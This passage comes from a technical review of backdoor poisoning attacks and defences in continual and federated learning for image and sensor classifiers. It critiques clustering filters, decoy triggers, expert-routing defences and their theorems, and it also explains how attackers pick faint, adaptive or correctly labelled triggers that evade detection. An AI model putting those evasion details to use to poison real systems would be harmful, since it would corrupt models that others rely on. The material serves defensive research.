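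They also give no accuracy on triggered images after the repair, so it is unclear how much of the backdoor would have remained. No further task followed the repair. DGR's generator had also learned from the poisoned images and might have kept producing checkerboards. DGR labels generated images with the previous version of the network, so these checkerboards would probably have done harm only if the repair had failed.

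The size check is a bigger problem. Zhong and colleagues knew to expect a group of about 3,000 because they had chosen the poisoning rate themselves. A real defender would not know this rate and would have to rely on the silhouette score. Some class always has the highest score, even in a clean task, so the defender would need a fairly strict threshold. If each clean class had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, a company that checked ten classes every month would have about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

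A lower poisoning rate would also make the poisoned group harder to find. k-means tries to minimise the total squared distance between the points and the centres of their groups. Splitting a class into groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ points, with centres a distance $d$ apart, reduces that total by

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\, d^2$$

With 3,000 poisoned images and about 6,000 real zeros, the reduction is $2000\,d^2$. With 60 poisoned images, it is only about $59\,d^2$, so k-means might instead split the real zeros by some ordinary difference in handwriting. The 60 images would have to lie almost six times as far from the real zeros to give the same reduction. Zhong and colleagues did not try the method at such low rates, or against their own stealthier attack, which spreads parts of the checkerboard over several tasks.

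The timing of the poison may have helped the defender too. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) plotted ResNet18's internal features for triggered CIFAR-10 images. The triggered images lay in a fairly isolated region when the network started from clean pre-training, but were mixed in with the clean images when it started from random weights. DGR had learned from nine clean tasks before its tenth, which makes it more like the pre-trained network. Poison in the first task might have been much harder to separate.

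Attackers can also design poisoned examples not to separate from clean ones, though their success depends partly on the network. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) reports that, at a poisoning rate of 0.3% on CIFAR-10, examples from one such attack, Adap-Blend, stood out much more in a standard ResNet18 than in a modified ResNet20. The paper recommends training the network to enlarge the difference between clean and poisoned examples, instead of waiting for one to appear.

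*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes one such method, CT. The defender trains a network on the suspect data together with batches of clean examples that have random labels. The random labels disrupt what the network learns about real features, but the link between the trigger and the target label remains because none of those batches contains the trigger. The defender then suspects any training example whose label the network still predicts correctly. Unlike activation clustering, CT requires clean data, but it does not depend on the size of the poisoned group.

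In continual learning, a small task may also consist entirely of poisoned data. Pawlak and colleagues point out that most standard defences assume that only a small share of the data is poisoned, which is reasonable for one large dataset but not for a single batch from one supplier. If every example of a class in that batch carried the trigger, clustering would have no clean group to separate them from.

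Pawlak and colleagues' own method tests the task as a whole. The defender saves the weights before training on the task, then runs the task's data through the old and new versions of the network and measures how far the average activations have moved, adding up the distance layer by layer. If the distance builds up faster than it did for an early task that the defender assumes was clean, the defender restores the saved weights and skips the new task. The method was designed for attacks that make a model worse by corrupting images, such as by blurring them. A backdoor in 1% of the examples would probably change the averages too little to raise an alarm.

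### Faint triggers

Umer and Polikar's defence grew out of their own attacks, which used triggers too faint for people to see. In *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021), they drew a frame around handwritten digits by raising black pixels from 0 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 is white. Their main benchmark had five tasks, each with the same ten digits rotated by a different angle of up to 60 degrees. They added the frame to 1% of the training images in every task except the first, and labelled those images 0. They tested the model on first-task images with the frame added to every digit except the real 0s.

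*False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) repeated the attack with poison only in the last task. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the first task in both experiments. Online EWC is a variant of elastic weight consolidation, and DGR-D is a variant of DGR that labels generated images with the old model's probabilities for every class.

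| Learner | No attack | Poison in tasks 2 to 5 | Poison in task 5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 88 | 10 | 10 |
| SI | 88 | 11 | 14 |
| Online EWC | 87 | 10 | 11 |
| DGR | 96 | 12 | 11 |
| DGR-D | 97 | 11 | 11 |

An accuracy of 10% here means that the attack worked almost every time. About a tenth of the test images were real 0s without the frame. The models still classified these correctly, but they labelled nearly all the others 0. Accuracy on the other four tasks, which Umer and Polikar tested without the frame, hardly changed. Poisoning one task instead of four made little difference.

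The backward effect was much stronger than in the 2020 experiments on shuffled digits. One likely reason is that rotated digits look similar from task to task, while shuffling destroys the resemblance. Umer and Polikar expected attackers to benefit from such similarity. Consecutive months of pump readings are also similar, so a pump monitor may be closer to the rotated digits than to the shuffled ones. As in 2020, no clean task followed the poison, so these experiments do not show how long a faint trigger would last.

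The attack on DGR and DGR-D was harder in that the attacker needs some of the old data. These learners keep rehearsing clean imitations of old tasks, which gives them some protection. To overcome it, the attacker inserts triggered images from the first task into a later one.

The attack also worked on colour photographs. Umer and Polikar added a white-framed copy of each picture to the original at 1% strength, changing each pixel by less than three of the 255 brightness levels. On CIFAR-10, with two classes per task, ASR was 99% for DGR and 100% for DGR-D. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, it was 98% and 100%. The SVHN results are harder to interpret because many of the images might have received the target label anyway. Without an attack, the two learners classified only 63% and 55% of first-task images correctly, with just two labels to choose from.

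### Making the poison harmless

Umer (2023) proposed a defence against these faint triggers in the doctoral dissertation *Adversary Aware Continual Learning*, and a journal article with the same title appeared in 2024. The defender trains the network on a random, clearly visible decoy pattern, which is meant to overpower the attacker's faint one. The abstracts report considerable gains in robustness on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for learners that replay stored or generated examples. They do not give success rates or explain which labels go with the decoy.

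The defender does not need to know the trigger's shape, size or position, the target label or which task the attacker is targeting. This helps because many defences fail when their assumptions about the trigger are wrong. Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small trigger and SentiNet for a compact region, but the faint frame runs around the whole picture. The decoy is meant to make the network classify even poisoned images correctly, so the defender does not have to identify them and avoids the kind of error that left 104 poisoned images behind in the clustering test.

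The weak point is Umer's premise that the visible pattern is "stronger" and the attacker's pattern "weaker". This is true for the human eye but not necessarily for a network. In their 2021 paper, Umer and Polikar themselves described the faint frame as "clearly visible to the classifier", since a classifier reads pixel values directly.

A rough calculation shows why. A frame five pixels wide along the edge of a 28-by-28 image covers 460 of its 784 pixels. If a neuron gives all of these pixels the same weight $w$, the frame raises the neuron's input by

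$$460 \times 0.03 \times w = 13.8\,w$$

A white 4×4 pixel square, with the same weight on each pixel, would raise the neuron's input by $16\,w$. The neuron can therefore respond to an invisible frame almost as strongly as to an obvious patch. The edges of these images are normally black, so little else there affects its response. The attack's near-perfect success is also evidence that the trigger is not weak.

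The decoy's frequency in training, rather than its brightness, might explain why it overrides the trigger. The attacker poisoned only 1% of one task, while a defender who controls training can put the decoy in as many examples as necessary. Varying the decoy's brightness and frequency separately would show which matters. If frequency does, the defence might also work against visible triggers. If brightness does, an attacker could respond with a bolder trigger, perhaps with little added risk of detection in sensor data, which people rarely inspect by eye.

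More recent work on fixed models suggests that a trigger is powerful because it is simple and repetitive, whether or not people can see it. Zhu and colleagues added a small branch to an image network, running directly from the input to the final classifier. Early in training, under five attacks, the branch had a higher ASR than the main network but lower accuracy on clean images. A few neurons can learn the pattern that triggered images share, but clean images vary widely and need a deep network.

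Zhu and colleagues turned this into a defence by using the branch as a trap. The network's prediction during training is a weighted mixture of the main network's and the branch's, and the defender throws the branch away at the end. The main network's weight for each example is

$$w_{\text{main}} = \frac{E_{\text{main}}}{E_{\text{main}} + E_{\text{branch}}}$$

where $E$ is the entropy of a prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. If the main network's entropy is 1.5 and the branch's is 0.5, the main network gets 75% of the weight. It can then learn clean examples that the branch happened to learn first. Unfortunately, it can learn the poisoned ones in the same way, so Zhu and colleagues added penalties that push the two parts to represent and label each example differently. A complex trigger may still be too hard for the branch to learn quickly, and the main network may then learn it instead.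 To prevent this, they also steer each part away from the features that the other learned in the previous pass through the data.

In tests against ten attacks on four image datasets, the trap outperformed ten other defences. A continual learner would probably need a new trap at every update, because a poisoned example in the replay buffer could teach the main network the trigger after the defender discards the previous trap.

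Other researchers have tried to override a backdoor with a second one, an approach closer to Umer's decoy. In *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023), the defender teaches the network to ignore the trigger whenever a harmless pattern, called a stamp, is also present. Unlike in Umer's method, the defender must already have identified a small set of poisoned examples. PDB, another method for fixed models, also plants a defensive backdoor during training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* classes it among the defences that assume a stronger defender.

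Umer and Polikar's decoy is the AACL defence that had little effect on BadGCL in Li and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used graphs, which differ greatly from photographs, so they do not contradict the reported gains on images. But the decoy was meant to exploit inconspicuous triggers, and BadGCL's trigger was deliberately inconspicuous.

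## Purification and separate experts: the 2026 image experiments and their theory

Zhong and colleagues looked for poison in a network that had already learned the trigger. Lin and colleagues instead filter each task before the model trains on it, and confine whatever gets past the filter to one small part of the model. Across three image benchmarks and three attacks, their final ASR was between 0.07 and 1.20%, with clean accuracy above 90%. These results are excellent, but it is much less clear which part of the method produced them.

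### Filtering a task before training

The system is built around ViT-B/16, an image network that comes already trained on ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Lin and colleagues freeze this network, which they call the backbone, and use it only to turn each image $x$ into a list of numbers, its features $F(x)$. They then scale the features to length 1:

$$u(x) = \frac{F(x)}{\lVert F(x)\rVert}$$

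Since the backbone never trains on the incoming tasks, poison in those tasks cannot change how it describes an image.

When a task arrives, the defender first checks the labels. Lin and colleagues assume that the defender knows which classes the task may contain, so the defender sets aside any image with a label outside that set as suspicious. The defender then uses k-means to split the features of each remaining class into two groups.

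Next, the defender must decide which group to distrust. Lin and colleagues expect images that share a trigger to resemble one another more than ordinary images of a class do. They therefore mark as suspicious the group whose members lie closer to their centre on average, and keep the other. The rule does not depend on group size, so in a clean class it could set aside most of the good images.

To limit the damage, the defender keeps a whole class if it has fewer than ten examples or if k-means fails to produce two groups. The defender also keeps a class if the smaller group holds more than 35% of it and the class is at most 1.5 times the median class size. This last rule is meant to protect classes that naturally come in two kinds.

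The numbers 35% and 1.5 are consistent with each other only when all classes start out the same size, as they do in benchmarks but not in most machine data. With equal classes, if 35% of the images labelled "cat" were really poisoned pictures of other things, the cat class would have grown to at least $1/(1-0.35) = 1.54$ times its normal size, and the exception would not apply.

### Second chances for suspicious images

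The defender now creates an expert for the task. It consists of a small layer that transforms the backbone's features and a linear classifier that receives both the original and transformed features. The defender trains the expert on the retained images for five epochs (passes through the data), a stage Lin and colleagues call the warm-up.

They then try to recover the suspicious images. Every expert trained so far classifies each one, and the most confident answer becomes its provisional label $y'$. A triggered picture of a bird that arrived labelled "aeroplane" might get the label "bird" back, and training on it would then teach the expert to ignore the trigger. But an expert that has already learned the backdoor may confidently answer "aeroplane".

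To catch such mistakes, the defender calculates the gradient, the direction in which training on the image would push the classifier's weights for $y'$. The defender compares it with a stored reference gradient, computed from the average features of that class:

$$D = 1 - \cos(\nabla, \nabla') = 1 - \frac{\nabla\cdot\nabla'}{\lVert\nabla\rVert\,\lVert\nabla'\rVert}$$

Here $\nabla$ is the image's gradient and $\nabla'$ is the reference gradient. The image rejoins the training data, with its new label, only if $D$ is below a threshold $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the two gradients can differ by an angle of up to about 53 degrees. The expert then trains for one more epoch on both the retained and the relabelled images.

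Despite the name, this test has little to do with gradients. For a linear classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the weights of class $y'$ is

$$\nabla = (p - 1)\,h$$

where $h$ is the vector that enters the classifier and $p$ is the probability that the expert gives to $y'$. If $p$ is 0.7, the gradient is $-0.3h$, and if $p$ is 0.99, it is $-0.01h$. Both point in the same direction, and the cosine depends only on direction. The reference gradient has the same form, so $D$ is simply the cosine distance between the image's features and the class's reference features. How confident the expert is makes no difference.

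Lin and colleagues acknowledge this cancellation. They also plot the suspicious images by gradient score and by feature distance, and find that only the gradient score separates them. But the feature distance used only the backbone's output, while the gradient score also used what the expert's extra layer had learned, which probably explains the better separation. They point out that a proper comparison would apply both measures to the same vectors.

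The cancellation also undermines their theorem about recovery, which says that some threshold will always separate reliable labels from unreliable ones if the gradients of the unreliable images differ enough from the reference. One step of the proof assumes that a gradient at distance $\gamma$ from the reference $g^*$ must have

$$D \ge \frac{\gamma^2}{2\lVert g^*\rVert^2}$$

If a gradient points the same way as $g^*$ but is three times as long, its distance from the reference is $2\lVert g^*\rVert$. By the theorem, $D$ should then be at least 2, but it is 0. Such cases are easy to produce. If different experts extract the same features from two images but classify them with different confidence, say 70% and 90%, the gradients differ in length by exactly this factor. Assuming a difference in angle could repair the theorem, but that would come close to assuming its conclusion.

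In practice, the test seems to work when the threshold $\lambda$ is low. On CIFAR-10, ASR was at most 0.02% for $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3, 0.31% at 0.5 and 2.70% at 0.7. Lin and colleagues could find this range because they had planted the trigger and could measure ASR. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot tune the threshold this way and would do best to choose a low one.

### Choosing an expert

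After training, the defender freezes the expert and stores a prototype for each of its classes: the average of the features $u(x)$ over the retained and relabelled images, scaled back to length 1. When the model is in use, nobody tells it which task an image came from. It finds the nearest prototype among all classes of all tasks, and the expert that owns that prototype makes the prediction:

$$i^* = \arg\min_i\, \min_j \lVert S_{i,j} - u(x)\rVert$$

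$S_{i,j}$ is the prototype of class $j$ in task $i$. The backbone has never learned to associate the trigger with anything, so a small patch should barely affect which prototype is nearest. Choosing the most confident expert instead would help an attacker, because an expert with a backdoor tends to be very confident when the trigger is present and would be chosen for triggered images from every other task.

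Lin and colleagues prove that routing is stable under certain conditions, and the basic argument is sound. Suppose the nearest wrong prototype is 0.8 away from the right one and contamination has moved each prototype by at most 0.05. An image within 0.35 of the true centre of its class is then less than 0.4 from the correct stored prototype and more than 0.4 from any wrong one. Their condition on the image leaves out part of the prototype error, so it needs to be slightly stricter. The theorem covers only the choice of expert, so a correctly routed image can still reach an expert that has learned the backdoor.

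The experts add a modest amount of memory. With ten experts the model has 91.1 million parameters, compared with 86.2 million for the baseline architecture, or about 0.5 million more per task. AIR, one of the comparison methods, reached 172.5 million. A model updated monthly would gain about 6 million parameters a year. The relabelling step also gets slower with each new expert, because every expert has to classify every suspicious image. The system stores only the experts, the prototypes and the reference gradients, not old images, so an attacker has no replay buffer to poison.

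### Results on three image benchmarks

Lin and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten, and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, into 20 tasks of ten. They poisoned 5% of the training images in every task. All three attacks relabelled the poisoned images as a target class. BadNets used a white square in the bottom right corner. The latent backdoor of Guo and colleagues also used a fixed patch. CBACL blended a pattern into the whole image at 20% strength and added a training objective to pull the features of triggered images towards those of the target class.

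The latter two attacks may be weaker here than in their original settings. Guo and colleagues hid their backdoor in stable neurons of a shared network that keeps changing, and an attacker has no such neurons to train in a frozen backbone. Their study also excluded models with separate experts.

The comparison includes 11 other methods. Five are ordinary continual learners without a backdoor defence, two are defences against adversarial examples, and Lin and colleagues class the other four as backdoor defences. All used the same pre-trained backbone, and those with a replay buffer could store 500 images. The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-100, in per cent:

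| Method | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, BadNets | ASR, BadNets | ASR, latent backdoor | ASR, CBACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 39.81 | 33.03 | 40.66 | 42.12 | 41.24 |
| ER-ACE | 58.99 | 58.77 | 0.84 | 11.20 | 2.04 |
| GEM | 75.85 | 75.29 | 2.45 | 14.50 | 1.88 |
| AIR | 70.08 | 67.27 | 68.80 | 70.69 | 51.85 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.19 | 74.44 | 33.91 | 1.46 | 36.06 |
| FT-SAM | 39.19 | 40.68 | 11.17 | 15.40 | 18.20 |
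| Lin and colleagues | 93.20 | 90.94 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

Their method has the lowest ASR in every column and the highest accuracy. The undefended ER-ACE and GEM come close against BadNets and CBACL, but a defender cannot rely on this, because ER-ACE's ASR on Tiny-ImageNet was about 1% against two of the attacks and 68% against the latent backdoor.

The new method's experts trained for six epochs per task and the other methods for one, at the same low learning rate. That may explain why so many of the others did badly even without an attack. In a pilot study for *ProTPS* (2026), a classifier that chose the nearest class average, using a frozen CLIP network of the same size, reached 69.9% on CIFAR-100 after ten tasks. DER++ reached only 39.81%, despite training on every task, though the comparison is loose because CLIP learned from captioned pictures rather than from ImageNet. The experiments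 also leave out learners that train prompts for a frozen backbone. These would have been natural competitors, since *Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same architecture and pre-training on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks.

Most of the table comes from one run per cell, and some of the baseline numbers are odd, so the ranking of the baselines means very little. Fine-tuning scored 39.19% when all the training data were clean and 74.44% when 5% were poisoned. Its ASR was 1.46% against one fixed patch and 33.91% against another. On Tiny-ImageNet under CBACL, DER++ and the adversarial defence AFLC have the same accuracy and ASR to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. In a separate study with three runs, DER++ averaged 42.90% accuracy under BadNets with a standard deviation of 1.32, so the 33.03% in the main table is more than seven standard deviations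 away.

The new method's own accuracy on CIFAR-100 is more consistent, at 90.94% in the main run, 91.16% on average over three runs and 90.21% in another experiment. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 varies more. It was 99.10% under BadNets in the main run, but mostly between 92% and 94% when Lin and colleagues varied the threshold and the warm-up length.

The 93.20% accuracy is a little surprising. An expert essentially knows only its own ten classes, so at least 93.20% of images must reach the right expert. The CLIP classifier, which also chose the nearest class average, found the right class 69.9% of the time. If its mistakes had fallen evenly on the other 99 classes, one in eleven would have landed on a class from the same task, and about 73% of images would have reached the right expert. A backbone trained on ImageNet may be better suited to these photographs, but the gap between 73% and 93%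 is large. Measuring how often images reach the right expert would be easy and would settle the question.

### Which parts of the method matter

Lin and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured the effect under BadNets on CIFAR-100, with three runs each. Without separate experts, accuracy fell to 34.98%, but ASR stayed at 0.10%. Removing the purification instead raised ASR to the 27.54% given earlier, with accuracy still at 89.87%. The system therefore needs the experts to prevent forgetting and the purification to stop the backdoor.

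Relabelling seems to have very little effect in the complete system. Accuracy was 91.16% and ASR 0.08% with it, and 91.36% and 0.14% without it. Both differences are well within the variation between runs.

Another experiment gives a very different impression. There, Lin and colleagues added the parts one at a time:

| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Purification only | 55.68 | 3.22 |
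| With warm-up | 61.78 | 1.19 |
| With warm-up and relabelling | 90.67 | 1.47 |
| With prototype routing as well | 90.21 | 0.07 |

Here relabelling adds 29 points of accuracy. Lin and colleagues conclude that purification discards many good images, which harms the model, and that relabelling recovers them. But if that were the full explanation, removing relabelling from the complete system should also have lowered accuracy.

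A difference in routing could explain why the two experiments disagree. The first three versions chose the most confident expert, while the system without relabelling in the earlier experiment presumably still used prototypes. Experts trained on filtered data may be good at their own classes but badly calibrated against one another, so that the wrong expert often has the highest confidence. Relabelling would then fix a problem that prototype routing already avoids. If this is right, a defender could leave out the gradient test, its threshold and the growing computation needed to run every expert, and lose almost nothing. Checking this would take one more version in the same series of runs, with prototype routing and no relabelling.

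### Poison that its label gives away

The purification step combines two different filters, the label check and the clustering, but the experiments never test them separately. The label check could account for most of the step's effect.

Lin and colleagues describe one run in enough detail to see why. To study the gradient scores, they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with target label 0. Class 0 belongs to the first task, which contains classes 0 and 1. The second task contains only classes 2 and 3, so a poisoned image in that task arrives with a label that the task does not permit. The defender catches it without looking at the picture. The same happens in the third, fourth and fifth tasks:

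| Task | Permitted labels | Label on the poison | Caught by the label check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 6, 7 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 8, 9 | 0 | Yes |

If each task contains the same amount of poison, the label check alone catches 80% of it, with no false alarms. If every task used the same target label, the check would catch 90% on CIFAR-100 and 95% on Tiny-ImageNet. The later experts would also never train on label 0, so they would be very unlikely to predict it, with or without a trigger. A triggered picture of a ship would receive the label 0 only if the routing sent it to the first expert.

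Lin and colleagues do not state the target class for their main experiments. If they used a single label, as in the diagnostic run, much of the drop in ASR from 27.54% to 0.08% could come from the label check, which is a routine precaution. If they used a different, permitted label in each task, the label check caught nothing and the drop came from the clustering.

The average ASR of 0.07% over ten tasks is some evidence for the clustering, because it means that no single task had an ASR above 0.7%, including the one that contained the target class. Either the clustering worked on that task or the attack would have failed there anyway. The second is plausible because, without purification, the attack succeeded only about a quarter of the time on average, and that average does not show which tasks it succeeded on.

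The clustering may also fail to work as intended. According to *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), the usual separation between poisoned and clean activations emerges during training, but the frozen backbone has never trained on the trigger. It probably represents a car with a small white square in the corner and the label "bird" as a car, so the image stands out among the birds because of the car. On CIFAR-100, the poisoned images in the target class would come from up to nine other classes, so they should form a scattered group. The rule marks the compact group as suspicious and keeps the scattered one, so the defence might discard the clean images and train on the poisoned ones.

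The low ASR suggests that this did not happen, perhaps because the square affects the backbone more than expected. Counts of the poisoned images each filter caught, like those Zhong and colleagues gave for their clustering, would show what happened, as would a run with the label check alone.

An attacker can evade the label check by choosing a label that the current task permits. In domain-incremental learning, every task permits the same labels, so any of them will pass the check. For the pump monitor, the label the attacker wants is "normal", which is permitted every month.

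### Separated groups and wrong splits

If the label check finds nothing, everything depends on k-means splitting each class in the right place. Lin and colleagues offer a theorem which says that it will, provided the clean and poisoned images of a class have sufficiently distant centres. With $\Delta$ for the distance between the centres, the theorem requires

$$\Delta > \sigma_c + \sigma_p \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta > 2\left(\sigma_c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\rho)}{m_c}} + \sigma_p\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\rho)}{m_p}}\right)$$

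Here $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_p$ measure how widely the clean and poisoned images scatter around their centres, $m_c$ and $m_p$ are the numbers of images, and $\rho$ is the chance of failure that the defender accepts. Under these conditions, the two groups are supposed to match the clean and poisoned populations with probability at least $1-\rho$.

A simple case shows that this is false. Suppose 950 clean images lie on a line, in a bell curve around 0 with $\sigma_c = 1$, and 50 poisoned images lie at a single point, so that $\sigma_p = 0$. For $\rho = 5\%$ the second condition requires only that $\Delta$ exceed 0.18, so the first condition is stricter, and any distance above 1 should be enough.

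Suppose the poison sits at 2. As in the digit example, k-means prefers the split with the largest product of the two group sizes and the squared distance between their centres. The correct split scores

$$950 \times 50 \times 2^2 = 190{,}000$$

Now cut the clean images in half at 0 instead. The left half has 475 images with an average of $-0.80$. The right half has the other 475, with an average of $0.80$, together with the 50 poisoned ones at 2, for a combined average of 0.91. The centres are 1.71 apart, and the score is

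$$475 \times 525 \times 1.71^2 \approx 730{,}000$$

K-means easily produces the wrong split because it tends to make groups of similar size, a tendency that He (2024) calls the uniform effect in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*. In simulations for *Individual-heterogeneous sub-Gaussian Mixture Models* (2026), k-means also made more mistakes the more the groups differed in size.

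For a general distance, the correct split scores $47{,}500\,\Delta^2$ and the halved one about $249{,}375\,(1.52 + 0.095\,\Delta)^2$. The two are equal when

$$\Delta \approx 4.5$$

The poison therefore has to lie about 4.5 clean standard deviations away before the correct split even beats this crude alternative, while the theorem asks for little more than one. (Other cuts can score higher still, so the distance at which k-means really gets the split right is larger.)

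The required distance falls as the share of poison rises, to about 3.4 standard deviations at 10% and 2.4 at 31%. The experiments may include both ends of that range. Suppose the target class is in the current task and the attacker chooses images at random. On CIFAR-10, 5% of a task is 500 images. Half of them already belong to the target class, so the other 250 are mislabelled and join 5,000 genuine images, making up just under 5% of the class. On CIFAR-100, 225 mislabelled images join 500 genuine ones and make up 31%. Clustering is therefore easier on CIFAR-100, even though the poisoning rate is the same.

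The filter's exceptions make matters worse when k-means splits a class roughly in half. With the poison at 2, the best possible split puts about 47% of the images in the smaller group. Because that is above 35% and the class is only about 5% larger than normal, the defender concludes that the class naturally contains two kinds of image and keeps all of it, including the 50 poisoned images.

K-means can wrongly split even equal groups that don't overlap. *Probably certifiably correct k-means clustering* (Iguchi, Mixon and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which half of each group's points lie one unit to the left of its centre and the other half lie one unit to the right. If the centres are less than $1+\sqrt{3} \approx 2.73$ apart, the best k-means split puts only the leftmost points in one group and everything else in the other. Each group has a standard deviation of 1, so centres 2.5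 apart satisfy the first condition of Lin and colleagues' theorem, and with enough points they also satisfy the second.

The proof goes wrong at the start, where it bounds how far the averages of the clean and poisoned images can be from the true centres. This assumes the images are already sorted into clean and poisoned, which is what the clustering is supposed to do. Valid guarantees for k-means exist, but they are weaker. Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and Its Variants*, prove that the standard algorithm reaches a very small error if it starts from suitable centres. Lin and colleagues start it from ten different sets of centres, which protects against a bad start but not against a wrong split that has the best score.

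The filter's clustering may well work on these image benchmarks despite this example, which puts all the variation of the clean class on one line. Real features have many dimensions. If a class varies a little in each of them, splitting it in half along any one gains less, so the poison can be closer to the class and still be separated from it. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the clustering to work on other data.

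### Theory for attacks on many tasks

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, reach more guarded conclusions about a different kind of learner. They study models that use one set of weights for all tasks and penalise changes to it from one task to the next, as elastic weight consolidation does. The attacks they study increase overall error instead of planting a trigger.

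Their main result is that no choice of penalty guarantees that the model will approach the best possible accuracy if an attacker poisons a fixed share of all tasks and can shift the data systematically. This holds even if all the clean tasks come from the same distribution. The defender cannot tell a malicious shift from a legitimate change in the data, and a penalty strong enough to block the malicious shift also stops the model from learning legitimate changes.

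A defence is possible if the attacker can poison only a limited number of tasks, however long the sequence runs. Rejecting every task that changes the weights too much could throw out clean tasks, because a clean task can also cause a large change when it corrects the damage from an earlier, poisoned one. Hu and Duan therefore combine the last two weight changes into a score designed to cancel the influence of everything before them, so that the defender can judge the two latest tasks by themselves. They prove that the model converges when the defender uses this check.

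Lin and colleagues poison every task, so a single set of weights would be in the unfavourable situation, leaving aside the difference between backdoors and general damage. Frozen experts limit how far the damage spreads, but the defender still has to decide which examples in the current task to trust. That decision depends on the clustering, and the defender cannot correct the expert later.

### Attacks designed to blend in

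Lin and colleagues acknowledge that purification may fail if triggered images stay close to clean images of the target class in the feature space, and that they did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. Such attackers already exist for fixed models. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), the attacker makes the trigger from the target class itself, by cutting a different random piece from a small picture of a dog's face for each poisoned image and blending it in. The triggered images then share real dog features but no fixed pattern, which should make them harder to separate from clean dog images and harder to recognise as a compact group.

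All three attacks in the experiments changed the labels, so the frozen backbone can help reveal a mismatch between an image's label and its main content, such as a car labelled as a bird. An attacker could also leave the labels unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues poisoned a frozen-backbone learner with correctly labelled images, which have no such mismatch.

Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that the fixed threshold for relabelling is a limitation, since tasks and attacks may differ too much for one value to suit them all. They also note that their tasks have known boundaries. The defence needs those boundaries at every stage to determine which labels to permit, when to run the clustering, and when to freeze one expert and start the next.

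## Long-running federated training: why small leaks accumulate

Lin and colleagues' filter, like most of the defences so far, needs to look at the training examples. Federated learning rules this out. Many devices train one shared model on their own data and send a central server only the changes to the weights. Suppose 500 pumping stations want a common fault detector but do not want to hand over their readings. In each round, the server sends the current weights $\theta_r$ to a random sample of $n$ stations, known as clients. Each client trains briefly on its own readings and returns an update $\Delta_c$, the change that this training made to the weights. The server then averages the updates:

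$$\theta_{r+1} = \theta_r + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\Delta_c$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how far the server moves the weights. If an attacker controls the vibration sensor at one station, the server receives another list of numbers from that station but not the sensor readings, so it cannot search those readings for the ripple.

Many IoT systems suit this arrangement because their devices are scattered, the owners want to keep their data private, and the data keep changing. In *Incremental Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks*, Ur Rehman, Bahsi and Kalakoti (2026) trained a shared attack detector on traffic from networked medical devices, adding new attack families in successive periods. They were studying forgetting, so their experiments included no tampering with the training.

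### Backdoor leakage

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, studied backdoor defences in long-running federated training. A filter may stop most malicious updates in any one round, but it rarely stops all of them, and the model eventually learns the backdoor from those that get through. They call this backdoor leakage.

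Take a hypothetical server that samples 100 clients a round, of which 3% are malicious, and a filter that stops 95% of those. Over 12,000 rounds, the number of poisoned updates that get through is

$$100 \times 0.03 \times 0.05 \times 12{,}000 = 1{,}800$$

That is only about one poisoned update every seven rounds, or 0.15 per round. More than a million honest updates get in over the same period, so the poisoned share stays at about 0.15%. Whether the attack succeeds also depends on how fast honest training weakens the backdoor. In a very simple model, each poisoned update strengthens the backdoor by one unit and honest training removes a fraction $d$ of its strength every round. The strength then levels off at $0.15/d$, which is 150 units if $d$ is 0.1% and 1,500 if $d$ is 0.01%. A method against forgetting that also protects the backdoor makes $d$ smaller, so the same leak produces a stronger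 backdoor.

Wang and colleagues tested leakage on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The server sampled 50 clients a round, 3% of them malicious. Each malicious client held ten pictures of a 7 with a black square in the corner, labelled 1. The competing defences included Multi-Krum, which keeps only updates close to their neighbours, and RFA, which replaces the average with a kind of median. Others limited the size of updates or added noise to them. Over 12,000 rounds, the ASR against every competing defence approached 100%. It approached about 100% on CIFAR-10, 85% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on Tiny-ImageNet.

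Because these attackers never stopped, their backdoor didn't have to survive long periods of clean training, and the fading that Guo and colleagues saw in ordinary backdoors would offer little protection. But the data never changed, and a company with unchanging data could stop training once the model was good enough. Leakage is a problem for those who have to keep training, and how soon it becomes a problem depends on the schedule, since 12,000 rounds take 500 days at one round an hour and 1,000 years at one a month.

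### When stopping early works

One defence is to stop training before the model learns the backdoor. This worked on EMNIST with 3% malicious clients, where accuracy on clean digits reached 99% while ASR was still at most 1%. With 25% malicious clients, the model learned the backdoor faster than the digits, so there was no good moment to stop.

This helps to explain why anti-backdoor learning, which relies on networks learning triggers *faster* than real features, can also work. Whether a network learns the trigger or the real features first depends on how much poison there is and how hard the real task is. Wang and colleagues concluded that early stopping needs a filter to reduce the malicious share first. But a model that stops training early also stops adapting to new data, so they use two models.

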